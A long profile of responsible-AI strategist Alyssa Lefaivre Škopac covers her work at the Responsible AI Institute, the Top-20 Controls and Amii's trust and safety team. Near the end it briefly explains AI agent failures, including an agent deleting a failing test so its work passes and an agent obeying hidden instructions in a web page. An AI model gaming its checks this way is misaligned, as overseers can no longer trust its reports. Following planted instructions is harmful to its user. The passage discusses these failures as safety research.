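# Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac: career from the Responsible AI Institute to Amii

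## How did Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac come to responsible AI, and what did she do at the Responsible AI Institute?

Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac is a Canadian specialist in responsible AI, which involves helping organisations use artificial intelligence while limiting its risks. She works in Edmonton, Alberta, as Director of AI Trust and Safety at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), one of Canada's three national AI institutes. According to a Leadership Canada profile, she leads a research team there on the safety of the most advanced AI systems, and Amii's *AI Trust & Safety* page lists her as co-author of two papers from July 2026. Her background is in business development, and her first known post in responsible AI was at the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit in Austin, Texas, where her job was to recruit members and partners.

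Lefaivre Škopac appears to have joined the Responsible AI Institute in about 2021, since the Institute wrote in a staff notice of late 2023 that she was moving up to a new role "after two impactful years". She still held that role on 26 June 2024, when she moderated an online panel described in the Institute's *The Impact of AI on Sustainability & ESG* (2024). She seems to have left that summer, because she was working as an independent strategist by 27 September 2024, when *Geoff Schaefer and Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac on AI Adoption Best Practices* (Frazier, Lefaivre Škopac and colleagues, 2024) was released as an episode of the podcast of Lawfare, a site on law and national security. Amii hired her in January 2025 as its first director for trust and safety, according to its *The Foundation of Trust* (2025).

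### Responsible AI, assessment and certification

Lefaivre Škopac acknowledged in the episode with Frazier and colleagues that responsible AI has no standard definition. Her own definition covers the tools, practices and staff an organisation needs to use AI at scale while limiting the risks. She tends to avoid the phrase "ethical AI" because ethics differ between people and between countries. Her fellow guest Geoff Schaefer, head of responsible AI at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, defined responsible AI as ethics plus governance plus safety. In this field, governance means the rules, roles and checks that direct how an organisation builds and uses AI.

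Her definition leaves a good deal to each organisation. She gave the example of a company that could gain a lot of productivity from an AI system but might then lay off part of its workforce. In her view, how much responsibility the company has to those workers will differ from one employer to another. That is probably true, but if each company sets its own definition, it can choose one it meets, which makes it hard for outsiders such as customers or regulators to judge whether its use of AI is responsible.

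Conformity assessment is one way around this. An assessor breaks a written standard into requirements, collects evidence on each, and reports which ones the system or organisation meets. Certification adds a public declaration by the certifying body that the system or organisation has passed, which the holder can show to others. The Institute has offered both. When the software company SkyHive joined in 2022, its founder, Sean Hinton, described the certification as assurance that developers had designed, built and deployed a system in line with the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries.

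Such a statement is useful to a buyer who cannot inspect a product, and Purdue University's *Responsible AI Institute* page, written for a partner organisation, mentions buyers of AI alongside those who create and sell it. The statement's usefulness depends on what the assessor examined. An organisation can have sound procedures on paper and still run a model that performs badly for some of its users, so a good result for the organisation does not show that each of its systems works well.

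Lefaivre Škopac describes a "trust sandwich" with regulation at the top, formal standards in the middle, and certifications, best practices and industry guidance at the bottom. The advantage of those in the bottom layer is that their owners can revise them faster than a legislature can amend a law or a standards committee can agree on a text. She presented them as adding to regulation, not replacing it.

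### How the Institute works

The Responsible AI Institute dates from 2016 and calls itself "member-driven". Its members are mostly companies. Those that joined in late 2022 were technology firms, several of which sold AI for hiring, healthcare staffing or securing other AI systems. Larger companies followed, and in April 2024 the Responsible AI Institute (2024) announced that the chemicals group Dow, the accounting network KPMG and the compliance-software company OneTrust had joined. It listed Amazon Web Services, Boston Consulting Group, Booz Allen Hamilton, Shell and Chevron among its existing members.

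What members get is a mixture of help, company and publicity. Responsible AI Institute's *Join Visionary Leaders in Shaping the Future of Responsible AI* set out three tiers as they stood in early 2025, a few months after Lefaivre Škopac had gone:

- An Advocate received guidebooks, quarterly updates on regulation, the right to use the Institute's logo, and a baseline assessment of how mature its AI governance was, with a report on the gaps.
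- A Steward could choose to have a particular AI system assessed instead of the whole organisation, and could appear in the Institute's events and on its podcast.
- A Leader could have the assessment tailored, publish jointly with the Institute, and sublicense the organisational assessment for use with its own clients.

The assessments take staff time. In an undated notice about new policy analysts, the Responsible AI Institute said the analysts would help members measure their maturity and evaluate and improve their AI systems, and would advise them through workshops and reports. Members also join to learn from one another. Chris Bruman, Dow's chief data and analytics officer, said in the 2024 announcement that membership gave the company insights from other industries and large enterprises. An executive at the recruitment-software company SeekOut made a similar point when it joined in 2022.

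A membership organisation like the Institute needs someone to recruit members, because it depends on their support and because its services are of little use without enough people in the peer network or enough buyers who recognise its certificates. The notice about the analysts also introduced Steve Lewis as Head of Growth, and it suggests that such a post involves winning and keeping members, creating demand and taking the Institute's services to market. Lefaivre Škopac's last title at the Institute included both "growth" and "partnerships", so her work probably overlapped with his, although no source says that Lewis took over from her.

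The arrangement is awkward because the organisations that the Institute assesses also support it, much as companies pay their own auditors. The Institute currently answers this concern in *Build AI governance with independent support* by saying that it has no commercial stake in its members' AI systems. That addresses one kind of conflict, but the Institute, like any membership body, still has an interest in keeping its members content. The only real protection against that is a standard that outsiders can read and an assessor who is willing to fail members.

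The Institute's membership has changed considerably since she worked there. In 2026 it has new tier names, and much of it is built around AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Responsible AI Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a programme called TrustX, which verifies that a member's agents meet stated requirements, and a separate certification route that begins with a maturity evaluation, continues with training and ends with a credential in a public registry. These details are not evidence of what the Institute offered in her time. In early 2024 it was still opening the first phase of an online hub of assessments and guidebooks for its members.

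### Before the Institute

Little is on record about her earlier career. *Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac*, a speaker biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), gives the fullest account. It credits her with more than 15 years in business and partnership development, mostly in emerging technology. Leadership Canada adds that her path was "decidedly non linear" and that she found her place in AI as a translator between topics and kinds of expertise. Her biographies don't name an employer before the Institute or a place of study.

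The IAPP biography gives her last title at the Institute, so it dates from between late 2023 and the summer of 2024. Its figure of 15 years therefore puts the start of her career no later than about 2009. If she joined the Institute in 2021, she had spent about 12 years in other work. Amii's current staff page, *Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac*, still gives "over 15 years", so the number is a minimum that nobody has updated.

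The biographies also can't be counted as separate sources. Energy Conference Network, which ran a Canadian conference on digital technology in oil and gas, printed the IAPP text almost word for word in its speaker listing. Organisers usually print what a speaker or the speaker's employer sends them, and that is most likely what happened here.

### Her posts and her work

A Responsible AI Institute press release about new members lists Lefaivre Škopac as Director of Partnerships and as the contact for journalists. The release gives no year but probably dates from December 2022, because it announces an event on 7 December and quotes a new member looking forward to 2023. At some point in 2023 she was Director of Partnerships and Market Development. Late that year she became Head of Global Partnerships and Growth, and by then a head of marketing was handling press inquiries.

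Under the division of work set out in the late-2023 notice, Amanda Lawson, newly promoted to AI policy manager, was to lead the workshops for members and carry out the Institute's policy priorities. Patrick McAndrew was to run the community of members day to day. Lefaivre Škopac was to enlarge that community, form strategic partnerships and build connections with the wider field. The notice gives her no role in carrying out assessments, so her knowledge of responsible AI at this stage probably came more from talking to the people who had to manage AI systems than from examining the systems. She described her background to Frazier as work with practitioners inside organisations, who kept asking her to tell them exactly what to do.

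IAPP credits her with closing partnerships with several Fortune 500 companies and helping to steer the Responsible AI Institute's strategy and product development towards emerging needs in the field. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation that she now advises, says in its biography *Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac* that she "led a period of significant growth".

These claims are plausible but hard to check, since neither biography names a company, a product or a figure. In April 2024, while she was head of partnerships, the Institute announced that multiple Fortune 500 companies had joined. The announcement quoted the Institute's executive director, Var Shankar, and did not mention her. A head of partnerships very likely helped recruit members of that size, and the growth in the Institute's membership between 2022 and 2024 fits the account of her work. But the Institute has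 not published anything that shows how much of that growth was due to her.

Lefaivre Škopac later worked with Schaefer and Ramsay Brown on the Top-20 Controls, a checklist for AI governance. Schaefer came from Booz Allen Hamilton, which was a member of the Institute by April 2024. Brown had brought his company, AI Responsibility Lab, into the Institute in December 2022, and the release announcing this listed her as the press contact. The sources do not say where the three met, but it is reasonable to guess that they met through the Institute's membership.

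She also spoke in public often. Her IAPP biography lists keynotes, interviews, podcasts and panels, with hosts including The Economist, ITN Business Network and the AI Summit. In 2024 she moderated a session on practical experience with responsible AI at IAPP's AI Governance Global conference. The oil and gas conference was in the same period. According to the biography, InspiredMinds, a company that organises AI conferences, named her one of the 65 most influential women in AI in 2023. IAPP does not explain how InspiredMinds chose the 65, so the listing is better evidence that people in the industry knew her than of any particular achievement.

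### The working group on AI and ESG

The best-documented project of her years at the Institute concerned ESG (environmental, social and governance), the three headings under which companies report to investors on matters such as emissions, treatment of staff and how their boards run them. In 2023, while still Director of Partnerships and Market Development, Lefaivre Škopac set up a working group on AI and ESG with Andrea Ruotolo, then global head of customer sustainability at the industrial automation company Rockwell Automation. *Bridging the Gap*, the Institute's post introducing the group, called it the first of its kind in the world.

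The founders reasoned that AI could both help and hinder a company's progress towards its ESG goals, and that few people had yet worked through the two effects together. Three others joined them: David Carlin, head of climate risk at the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative; Deval Pandya, vice president of AI engineering at the Vector Institute, Amii's counterpart in Toronto; and Roshni Joshi, a managing director of customer engineering at Google. All five took part in a personal capacity. The group's first task was a white paper on how to build measures of responsible AI into the ESG standards that companies already use.

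The Institute later published a white paper, *AI's Impact on Our Sustainable Future*. In its announcement, *Unveiling the Guiding Framework*, the Institute presented the paper as a continuation of the post about the working group. It described the contents as an introductory framework with relevant measures from both fields and several case studies, which sounds more modest than the original plan.

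Data Centre Magazine's profile *Andrea Ruotolo* connects Ruotolo with the paper. Lefaivre Škopac's involvement is less certain. She told Frazier that she had co-written a paper on AI and ESG as part of "a separate initiative" from the Top-20 Controls, but she gave no title. Given its subject and the group behind it, the white paper is probably the one she meant, but the announcement thanks the contributors without naming them.

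*AI's Impact on our Sustainable Future*, a summary by the finance association Swiss Sustainable Finance, explains how the framework works. A company should first ask what an AI project is for and whether that purpose fits its ESG goals. It should then assess the project's impact, be open about how the system works, decide who is accountable for it, and handle data ethically. The paper also compares AI's likely benefits and harms for individual ESG measures. For instance, AI can cut greenhouse gas emissions by making energy use more efficient, but its computing and data storage use a lot of energy. It can help a company hire a wider range of people, but it can also repeat any bias in its training data.

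Setting the two effects side by side does not show which is larger, and that matters in an example Lefaivre Škopac gave on the podcast. An organisation uses AI for an environmental purpose, perhaps carbon capture, and she asks whether it has considered the effects of the computing. She did not take the example further, but the comparison is simple. Carbon capture keeps carbon dioxide out of the air or removes it, so a plant that works better because of an AI model captures more. Training and running the model uses electricity, which releases carbon dioxide wherever it comes from fossil fuels. The project serves its goal only while the extra carbon dioxide captured exceeds the amount released, and a company can't tell whether it does without measuring both.

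At the panel Lefaivre Škopac moderated in June 2024, Boris Gamazaychikov, who worked on emissions reduction at the software company Salesforce, said that the most polluting models could emit far more than the most efficient ones, and that a model built for one purpose could use less energy than a general one and do that job better. Ruotolo, also on the panel, wanted companies to stop running AI governance and sustainability as separate departments. When they are separate, the people who choose the model may never see the emissions figures.

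Besides carbon emissions, Lefaivre Škopac mentioned the harm from data centres in parts of Latin America where water is scarce. She recommended to Frazier that organisations make a habit of assessing risk, with staff asking what an AI project does outside the area it is meant to improve. She rejects the label "AI expert" because she did not think one person could answer all of those questions. Somebody who is good at testing models may know little about policy or water.

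## What are the Top-20 Controls she helped develop, and how does she defend them?

In September 2024 Lefaivre Škopac presented the Responsible AI Top-20 Controls, a checklist for organisations starting to govern their use of AI, on the Lawfare podcast. The host introduced her as "an independent responsible AI strategist". In October the Responsible AI Institute announced that it had brought in a new head of growth during the third quarter. This fits her leaving that summer, although the announcement does not mention her.

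Amii (2024) advertised for a Director of AI Trust and Safety in its December newsletter, and she took the job in January 2025, so she worked independently for between three and seven months. No public source names a client from that time. Her biography at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) lists nothing between the Responsible AI Institute and Amii, and *IST Announces New Cyber, AI Adjunct Advisors* (2025) shows that her advisory post at IST came later. The podcast is the only dated work from those months. Most of the work on the Controls came earlier, while she was still head of partnerships.

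### Where the Controls came from

A control is a measure that an organisation puts in place to keep a risk within limits. The idea of a top 20 comes from cybersecurity. Schaefer told Frazier and colleagues that he had served for a time as acting chief security officer of a cryptocurrency start-up, though he lacked the technical background for the job. He went through the SANS Top 20, a list of security controls, asking what the company already had and where it needed to concentrate, and this gave him a plan of work. He thought responsible AI needed something similar, because it had many frameworks and sets of principles but few lists of things to do.

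The practitioners who asked Lefaivre Škopac for instructions were still setting up their AI governance and had no time to read 58-page documents. Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), of the AI governance company Credo AI, also saw a gap. They wrote that high-level standards lack concrete guidance on implementation, and they proposed their own set of controls.

According to the Responsible AI Institute's *Introducing the Responsible AI Top-20 Controls*, the project began with Booz Allen Hamilton and Mission Control AI, a company run by Ramsay Brown. Both had clients who wanted more specific advice, and Booz Allen's included the US federal government. The Institute worked with them on the list and became its steward.

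Much of the consultation took place on 22 March 2024 at the Leaders in Responsible AI Summit in Cambridge. According to Jesus College's *Leaders in Responsible AI Summit 2024* (2024), Mission Control AI sponsored the event, Booz Allen co-sponsored it, and delegates came from more than 60 organisations. Schaefer put the number of practitioners at about 75. The programme also covered how to protect elections from AI-generated media. In the afternoon, the delegates worked on best-practice guidelines for responsible AI, changing groups between sessions and presenting their findings to the room.

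It is not clear how much of the list the delegates wrote. Schaefer said they helped put together the first draft, drawing on their own difficulties and on what they would do if they could start again. The Institute says their feedback "further informed" the list, which suggests that a draft already existed. The delegates had one afternoon, as guests at an event sponsored by the two companies behind the project. Consulting them was a sensible way to find out what practitioners would find useful, but it can't show that organisations that follow the list have fewer problems with AI. Nobody involved appears to have tested that.

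Lefaivre Škopac's individual contribution is hard to identify. Frazier introduced both guests as having helped develop the Controls, but the Institute's page lists no individual authors, and she left Schaefer to describe the workshop. She explained that the group wanted plain language and borrowed terms from documents that organisations might already know, such as President Biden's executive order on AI and the publications of NIST, the US standards agency. She also took part in what she called a big debate about the name.

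The Responsible AI Institute's page is undated, but the Institute probably published it in summer 2024. It appears above a June 2024 press release on the Institute's *News, Blog & More* page, and in it the Institute promises a review "later in 2024".

### What the 15 controls cover

The Institute numbers the controls from 1 to 15 without dividing them up, but they fall fairly naturally into three groups.

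| Area | Controls |
|---|---|
| Leadership and staff | Engage executives; align organisational values and incentives; activate the AI governance team; integrate responsible AI into roles and responsibilities; engage employees; continuous education |
| Risk management | Establish an AI risk management strategy; inventory AI assets; conduct impact assessments; implement adaptive risk controls |
| Monitoring and outside parties | Continuously monitor the AI lifecycle; manage third parties; manage emerging regulatory compliance; develop an incident response plan; engage impacted stakeholders |

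The first six controls are about people, and risk doesn't come up until the seventh. That order makes sense for a beginner, since an inventory is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it.

Lefaivre Škopac pointed out that every organisation probably has AI already, often inside software bought for some other reason. Suppose a firm has used the same recruitment software for years. While taking inventory of its AI, the firm learns that an update has added a feature that ranks applicants, and that its recruiters now mostly read the applications at the top.

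The impact assessment comes next. The firm counts the applicants, because they are the people affected. Of the last 1,000, half were men and half were women. The software shortlisted 70 men and 30 women, which is 14 per cent of the men and 6 per cent of the women. This difference is a good reason to look further, but it does not prove that the ranking is unfair, because the two groups may have had different qualifications.

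Because the firm did not build the model, managing third parties would mean asking the supplier how it tested the feature, whether the firm can turn it off, and whether the supplier will give notice of the next change. Until it has answers, the firm can have recruiters read every application, which is a risk control. It should then repeat the count every few months, since another update could change the ranking again. An incident response plan would settle beforehand who replies when a rejected applicant complains and who can suspend the software.

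The titles list the firm's tasks in order, but they don't specify how large a difference between men and women is acceptable or which test to run. The Institute keeps further details in its online hub, which is free to join, but Schaefer said the first version deliberately avoided prescribing what each control means in a particular industry or how to measure progress there. He hoped a governance committee and an industry advisory group would later produce guides for individual sectors. Without such a guide, the firm in the example must set its own threshold, which is the hardest part of the exercise.

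### Who does the work

In many organisations, the first difficulty is finding somebody to take charge of responsible AI. Lefaivre Škopac called it "a little bit of an organizational hot potato", which falls to people in security, privacy, marketing or IT who may know little about it. In the recruitment example, IT may have bought the software while the personnel department uses it and the lawyers worry about it, and each could reasonably think another department is responsible for the ranking feature. The controls on the governance team and on staff roles are meant to settle who is responsible.

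She expected most users to be organisations of low to fairly high maturity, whose governance of AI was still developing. She hoped that companies with advanced programmes, such as Microsoft, would contribute their expertise. Schaefer made a broader claim, describing the list as "timeless and universal" and useful to organisations of any size, which could return to it occasionally as a check. Her view is easier to accept, because a company that already has a large responsible AI department is unlikely to learn much from an instruction to engage its executives.

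Frazier pressed both guests on the control about engaging employees, because staff may not welcome a conversation about a system that could replace them. Schaefer answered that employers should involve staff in the design and ask whether a proposed system would make the work easier or more complicated, and whether the company has chosen the right problem.

In Lefaivre Škopac's experience, some of the most valuable uses of AI have come from employees experimenting with their own tasks, more than from executives asking how AI could transform the business. She recommended collecting ideas from front-line staff and using them to shape the company's policy. She also favoured groups where employees from different functions and backgrounds, including women and people of different ethnicities, can discuss problems openly.

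The reasoning is sound, because the person who does a task usually knows which parts are slow and where a mistake would matter. But she gave no figures, and she only partly dealt with the problem that an employee who finds a way to automate most of a job has good reason to keep quiet about it. She accepted that AI would replace some jobs, thought that people were perhaps overstating the number, and expected employees who experiment with AI to be in a stronger position. That may be true of the employee who has the idea, but it is less reassuring for colleagues who do the same work. A company that wants honest suggestions would probably have to promise something about jobs first. The control on values and incentives could cover such a promise, but neither guest made the connection.

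### Responsibility washing

Frazier asked about "responsibility washing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company advertises environmental virtues it doesn't have. A company could hire a chief AI officer, issue a press release, tick off the list and consider its work done.

Lefaivre Škopac first objected to Frazier's word "compliance". She said nobody tests organisations against the Controls, because that is the job of certification and of formal standards such as ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. She shared his low opinion of companies that put principles on a website, hire one person and stop. The Controls were meant to move them on to implementation. She added that where laws such as the EU AI Act did not apply, most organisations did not have to do anything, so one that worked hard through the whole list would have achieved something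 significant.

Schaefer argued that the list's design guards against washing, because the controls are practical and an organisation that carries them out is already fairly mature. He worried more about ethical principles, which are easy to publish. The practitioners in Cambridge had told the group that principles alone would not get an organisation very far.

Both replies depend on the organisation having done the work, which an outsider can't know. Because nobody checks, a company can announce that it has adopted the Top-20 Controls after one meeting with its executives and a spreadsheet of software. Some of the titles make this easier, such as "Engage executives", because it isn't clear when that control is complete. An inventory at least produces a document that somebody could ask to see.

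The two guests also differed in how they described the maturity of an organisation that implements the list. Lefaivre Škopac said it would be towards the higher end. Schaefer, elsewhere in the interview, called the result the "minimal viable maturity level", and the Institute's page describes it as a baseline. These statements are compatible if most organisations were doing very little in 2024, which is likely. But a company could quote only the more flattering description in its publicity.

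Her distinction between guidance and testing is still fair. A firm that uses the list to find its own gaps benefits even if nobody verifies the result, as Schaefer's start-up did with the security list. But a firm that wants to reassure customers needs something else. The Responsible AI Institute's announcement *AMD Earns Responsible AI Institute Organizational AI Governance Verification Badge* describes one alternative, a badge that the chipmaker AMD received after an independent evaluation of its governance. Stanford Law School's *From Principles to Practice* presents a separate list of 48 controls meant to be auditable. Both are more demanding than a free list of 15 headings, which might deter a beginner from starting.

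### The missing five

Frazier also noticed that the top 20 had only 15 items. Lefaivre Škopac answered that the group had wanted a recognisable name, in line with existing standards, and had left room to add controls without renaming the list. She said its materials would make clear that the mismatch was deliberate.

Schaefer gave a more technical reason. He expected AI to change radically over the following 18 months, including through more competent agents, and did not want to write controls for systems that nobody had yet seen. The full list was meant to range from the whole organisation down to individual systems. Nearly all 15 published controls concern the organisation, so the missing five would probably have covered much of the technical side. He conceded that those five might be irrelevant three months after the group finished them.

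Waiting was defensible in 2024, but the 18 months ended in early 2026. In October 2026 the Institute still listed 15 controls on its page, with five more "on the horizon", and still said it would announce the governance committee soon. It had also promised to provide, within months, ways to implement each control, and to hold a first review with early adopters before the end of 2024. It does not appear to have published a revised list, the names of committee members or the results of a review. Lefaivre Škopac said on the podcast that companies were adopting the Controls, but she named none, and no adopter seems to have identified itself publicly since.

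The technical change that the authors were waiting for arrived, and the Institute responded with other products. In February 2025 it launched RAISE Pathways, a programme of assessments, training and badges (Responsible AI Institute, 2025). By April, according to a second announcement (Responsible AI Institute, 2025), the programme drew on more than 1,100 controls and 17 standards and guidelines, with separate badges for machine learning, generative AI and AI agents. Neither announcement mentions the Top-20, nor does the Responsible AI Institute's *Practical support for responsible AI governance*, which set out its services in November 2026.

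RAISE Pathways partly answers the objection about washing, since its badges depend on reviews of both the organisation and its systems. But it lacks the brevity that made the Top-20 attractive. A manager who had no time for a 58-page document will not read 1,100 controls, and will need the Institute's help to find the relevant ones.

The people behind the list have also changed jobs. Lefaivre Škopac went to Amii a few months after the interview, and the law firm Freshfields' podcast *Planning in Quicksand* introduces Schaefer as vice president of AI strategy and governance at the contractor Leidos. Their moves may help explain why work on the list stopped, though neither has said so publicly. The 15 headings remain usable, because a firm still needs to know what AI it has and who is responsible for it.

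### Whether government should do it

Frazier also asked why a private group was doing this work when Congress or the states could. Lefaivre Škopac replied by citing her "trust sandwich" and how quickly its bottom layer can change. Schaefer went further and doubted that lawmakers should write such detailed rules at all. He thought they should decide questions such as whether anyone may use facial recognition for surveillance, and leave others to run governance programmes.

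The division of labour is reasonable, and a law dictating how every company organises its AI committee would probably be bad. But the argument that guidance can change faster than a statute is weaker than it looked in 2024. Guidance changes faster only if somebody keeps revising it, and the Top-20 went two years without a new control. A legislature is slow, but it still has staff and a budget to revise a law after the people who drafted it change jobs.

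The Controls are also voluntary, so the organisations that use them are mostly those that already want to manage AI well. Lefaivre Škopac herself said that organisations "don't have to do anything" without a law that applies to them. A company that prefers not to know what its recruitment software is doing can ignore all 15, however good the guidance is.

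## What does she do at Amii, and which advisory posts does she hold?

Lefaivre Škopac next joined Amii, part of a research programme that the Canadian government funds and that has no regulatory power. Amii has two national counterparts, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Its researchers, called Fellows, mostly hold university posts, and a separate team works with companies. Amii is best known for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions.

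### How Canada's AI safety programme works

The federal government launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) describes CAISI's role as funding research and informing policy. The institute can't order a company to do anything. A federal bill on AI died when the prime minister prorogued Parliament in January 2025, the month Lefaivre Škopac joined Amii.

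*Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, a page from the federal department for innovation and industry (ISED), describes two parts of CAISI's research. The government directs some projects, and for the rest CAISI funds outside researchers through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). CIFAR's CAISI programme has $27 million and works with Amii, Mila and Vector.

The CIFAR programme initially offered two grants. Catalyst projects typically received $100,000 for up to a year, while research networks working on longer problems could get up to $700,000 over two or three years. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, reported the first ten Catalyst projects in June 2025. One of them, led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, looks for the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. By February 2026 the programme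 had sixteen projects, according to CIFAR (2026), including new ones worth $165,000 each that draw on game theory, statistics and physics.

These sums are small by the industry's standards. Lowey reported that Amazon expected capital spending of about US$25 billion a quarter in 2025, mostly on AI for its cloud business. At that rate, Amazon spends as much as the CIFAR programme's whole budget in under three hours. Catherine Régis, one of the programme's two directors, called the gap a challenge without easy solutions.

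The programme therefore began with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, loss of privacy and discrimination, and set aside the longer-term possibility that AI could threaten human survival. Its funding also excluded research on AI's environmental effects, including energy use, and so left out much of what Lefaivre Škopac's working group on AI and ESG had studied two years earlier.

Amii's researchers won some of the first Catalyst grants, but Amii has published two different lists of them. In October 2025 it named Matthew Taylor, Mi Jung Park and Randy Goebel, all Fellows. In January 2026 it named Taylor, Park and James Benoit, a postdoctoral fellow. Amii gave no reason for the change in either post. Benoit may have been working on a project with one of the Fellows, which would make both lists roughly right. Lefaivre Škopac is on neither list, since her job was to build a team within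 Amii.

### The team and its research agenda

Lefaivre Škopac is Amii's first Director of AI Trust and Safety and had no existing programme to take over. In *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026), she described 2025 as a year of laying foundations. By the time it was published, the team had five members: two applied research scientists, a machine learning engineer, a postdoctoral fellow and the programme's leader, who is presumably Lefaivre Škopac herself.

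One of the scientists, Montaser Mohammedalamen, studies how to make systems safe when they learn from experience and can observe only part of their surroundings (Amii, *Montaser Mohammedalamen*). Lefaivre Škopac described the year's work as setting a direction, agreeing on priorities and finding the right people. The division of labour resembles that at the Responsible AI Institute, where she built partnerships and her colleagues did the specialist work.

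The team chose reinforcement learning as its first subject. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, takes an action, and receives a number called a reward. Over many repetitions, it gradually comes to prefer the actions that bring more reward. Nobody has to show it the right action, so it can find solutions that its designers didn't know about. It can also find ways of earning the reward that they didn't want.

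Suppose an agent runs the pumps at a water plant and earns a reward for every kilowatt-hour it saves. It may learn to pump so little that the pressure drops in the streets furthest from the plant, because the reward depends only on electricity use. The designers can add pressure to the reward, but only if they think of it, and they will have missed other things. Revan MacQueen, an engineer at RL Core, which uses reinforcement learning in industrial plants, told Amii that plants still need human operators because things happen there that an agent can't handle alone.

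In October 2025, Amii gave two reasons for the choice: it already had the expertise, and reinforcement learning is a powerful technique whose safety problems will matter more as it matures. The water plant example understates the second reason, because AI companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models. By January 2026, Lefaivre Škopac was describing the agenda as the study of vulnerabilities in the most advanced models and of how to design and test safeguards for them.

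Amii chose the team's subject largely to suit its own strengths, without publishing a comparison of the risks. A team of five can't cover all of AI safety, and it makes sense to start with what their colleagues at Amii know best. But several of the harms at the top of CAISI's list, such as deepfakes and leaks of health data, have little to do with reinforcement learning in particular. Amii says that Fellows outside the team work on privacy, fairness and other subjects, which is reasonable as long as somebody funds that work.

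### Safety and innovation as a "false binary"

Lefaivre Škopac also spent much of 2025 talking to companies and executives about using AI safely, including at Upper Bound, Amii's main public event. She wrote that these conversations reinforced her view that "trust, safety, and innovation advance together". In October she had called the choice between safety and progress a "false binary", arguing that both matter and that Amii works on both.

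She was making this argument as governments were losing interest in safety. Karadeglija (2025), in *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*, described a worldwide shift towards AI adoption and noted that Canada's government planned to put the technology's economic potential first. A publicly funded safety programme had good reason to present itself as helpful to business. The directors of CIFAR's programme made much the same argument to Lowey in February 2025. Régis said that people won't adopt AI they think is unsafe, and that unforeseen safety problems would set adoption back. Her co-director, Nicolas Papernot, called safety a prerequisite for adoption.

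This argument is convenient, but it clearly holds in some cases. A hospital is unlikely to buy a diagnostic tool without evidence that it works, so testing the tool helps sell it.

Lefaivre Škopac offers only her conversations with companies as evidence, and she doesn't name a company or describe a case. The executives who seek out an institute's director of trust and safety are also more likely than most to care about safety already, so she would hear less from any executives who think testing is a waste of money.

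Trust is also different from safety. A customer who can't see inside a product may trust an unsafe one, or refuse a safe one after reading about an accident elsewhere. And the costs and benefits of safety often fall on different people. If a developer delays a product by three months to test it, a competitor gets three months of sales. The testing may prevent an accident that would have damaged the whole industry, but the developer bears the cost alone, so it does have to choose between testing and sales.

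These objections don't refute her modest claim that a country should want both safety and innovation. Researchers could test the stronger claim, that the two advance together in practice, by following companies for several years and checking whether those that did more safety work also put more AI into use and had fewer failures. Amii would be well placed to try this because it has many contacts in industry.

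### AI agents and reinforcement learning

The team's research began to appear in 2026. The paper that best explains its approach, *AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, is about AI agents built on language models, which might repair software or book a trip. McLean, Lee, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these agents' failures are problems that reinforcement learning researchers have studied for decades, and that the field's methods can help diagnose and address them.

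The argument mainly compares the definitions of an AI agent and a reinforcement learning problem. An AI agent pursues a long-term objective through actions whose consequences may appear only later. At each step it receives observations and some feedback on its progress, then acts. A reinforcement learning problem has exactly the same parts. McLean and colleagues set out this equivalence formally and conclude that the failures seen in agents today are instances of problems that reinforcement learning researchers described earlier.

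Standard reinforcement learning theory shows what such a diagnosis might look like. An agent usually tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The sum is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and the designer chooses γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1.

A software agent can make a quick repair that earns 5 points now but causes a failure that loses 10 points ten steps later. If γ is 0.9, the later failure counts as 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5 points, so the agent comes out 1.5 points ahead and makes the bad repair. If γ is 0.99, the failure counts as about 9 points and the agent doesn't make the repair, so its apparent recklessness in this case comes from a badly chosen γ.

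Often the reward leaves out the harm altogether. Suppose the same agent earns its reward when the software passes its tests, and it deletes the failing test. Changing γ won't help, because the deletion never lowers its reward. An established remedy is to count harms, such as deleted files, separately and require the agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected count below a fixed limit.

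Names and remedies for such failures are useful, and a developer who knows this literature could avoid repeating some old mistakes. But the equivalence shows less than the paper's title suggests. The definition of a reinforcement learning problem covers almost anything that acts over time and gets feedback, including a person learning to cook. A problem can fit that definition even if the field's methods won't solve it.

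Many of those methods need someone to express the reward or cost as a number. This is manageable for deleted files, but much harder for an instruction such as "don't embarrass the company". Some failures are also at least partly computer security problems. If an agent obeys hidden instructions in a web page, one can describe the page as an observation that an attacker has tampered with, but the agent still needs a way to tell its user's wishes from text it happens to read.

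Another difficulty is that researchers develop many of these methods in simulators, where an agent can crash a thousand times without doing any damage. Amii's *ICML 2026* (2026) lists the institute's work at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, including a paper by Matthew Vandergrift, Esraa Elelimy and Martha White. They argue that researchers who set out to study learning in the real world can end up finding tricks that only work in the simulator. A safety method that relies on such tricks might fail when an agent has access to somebody's actual email.

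McLean and colleagues seem to accept part of this. They end by asking the two groups of researchers to work together, and they expect real agents to expose fundamental gaps in the benchmarks and theory of reinforcement learning. This position is more cautious than the paper's title and easier to defend.

They also start from the observation that scientific understanding has not kept up with the spread of AI agents, and that agents have caused harm as a result. This is hard to reconcile with Lefaivre Škopac's statement that safety and innovation advance together, since her own paper describes companies going ahead with agents while safety fell behind. She could reply that the harm will eventually slow adoption. That may be true, but then safety and innovation advance together only in the long run.

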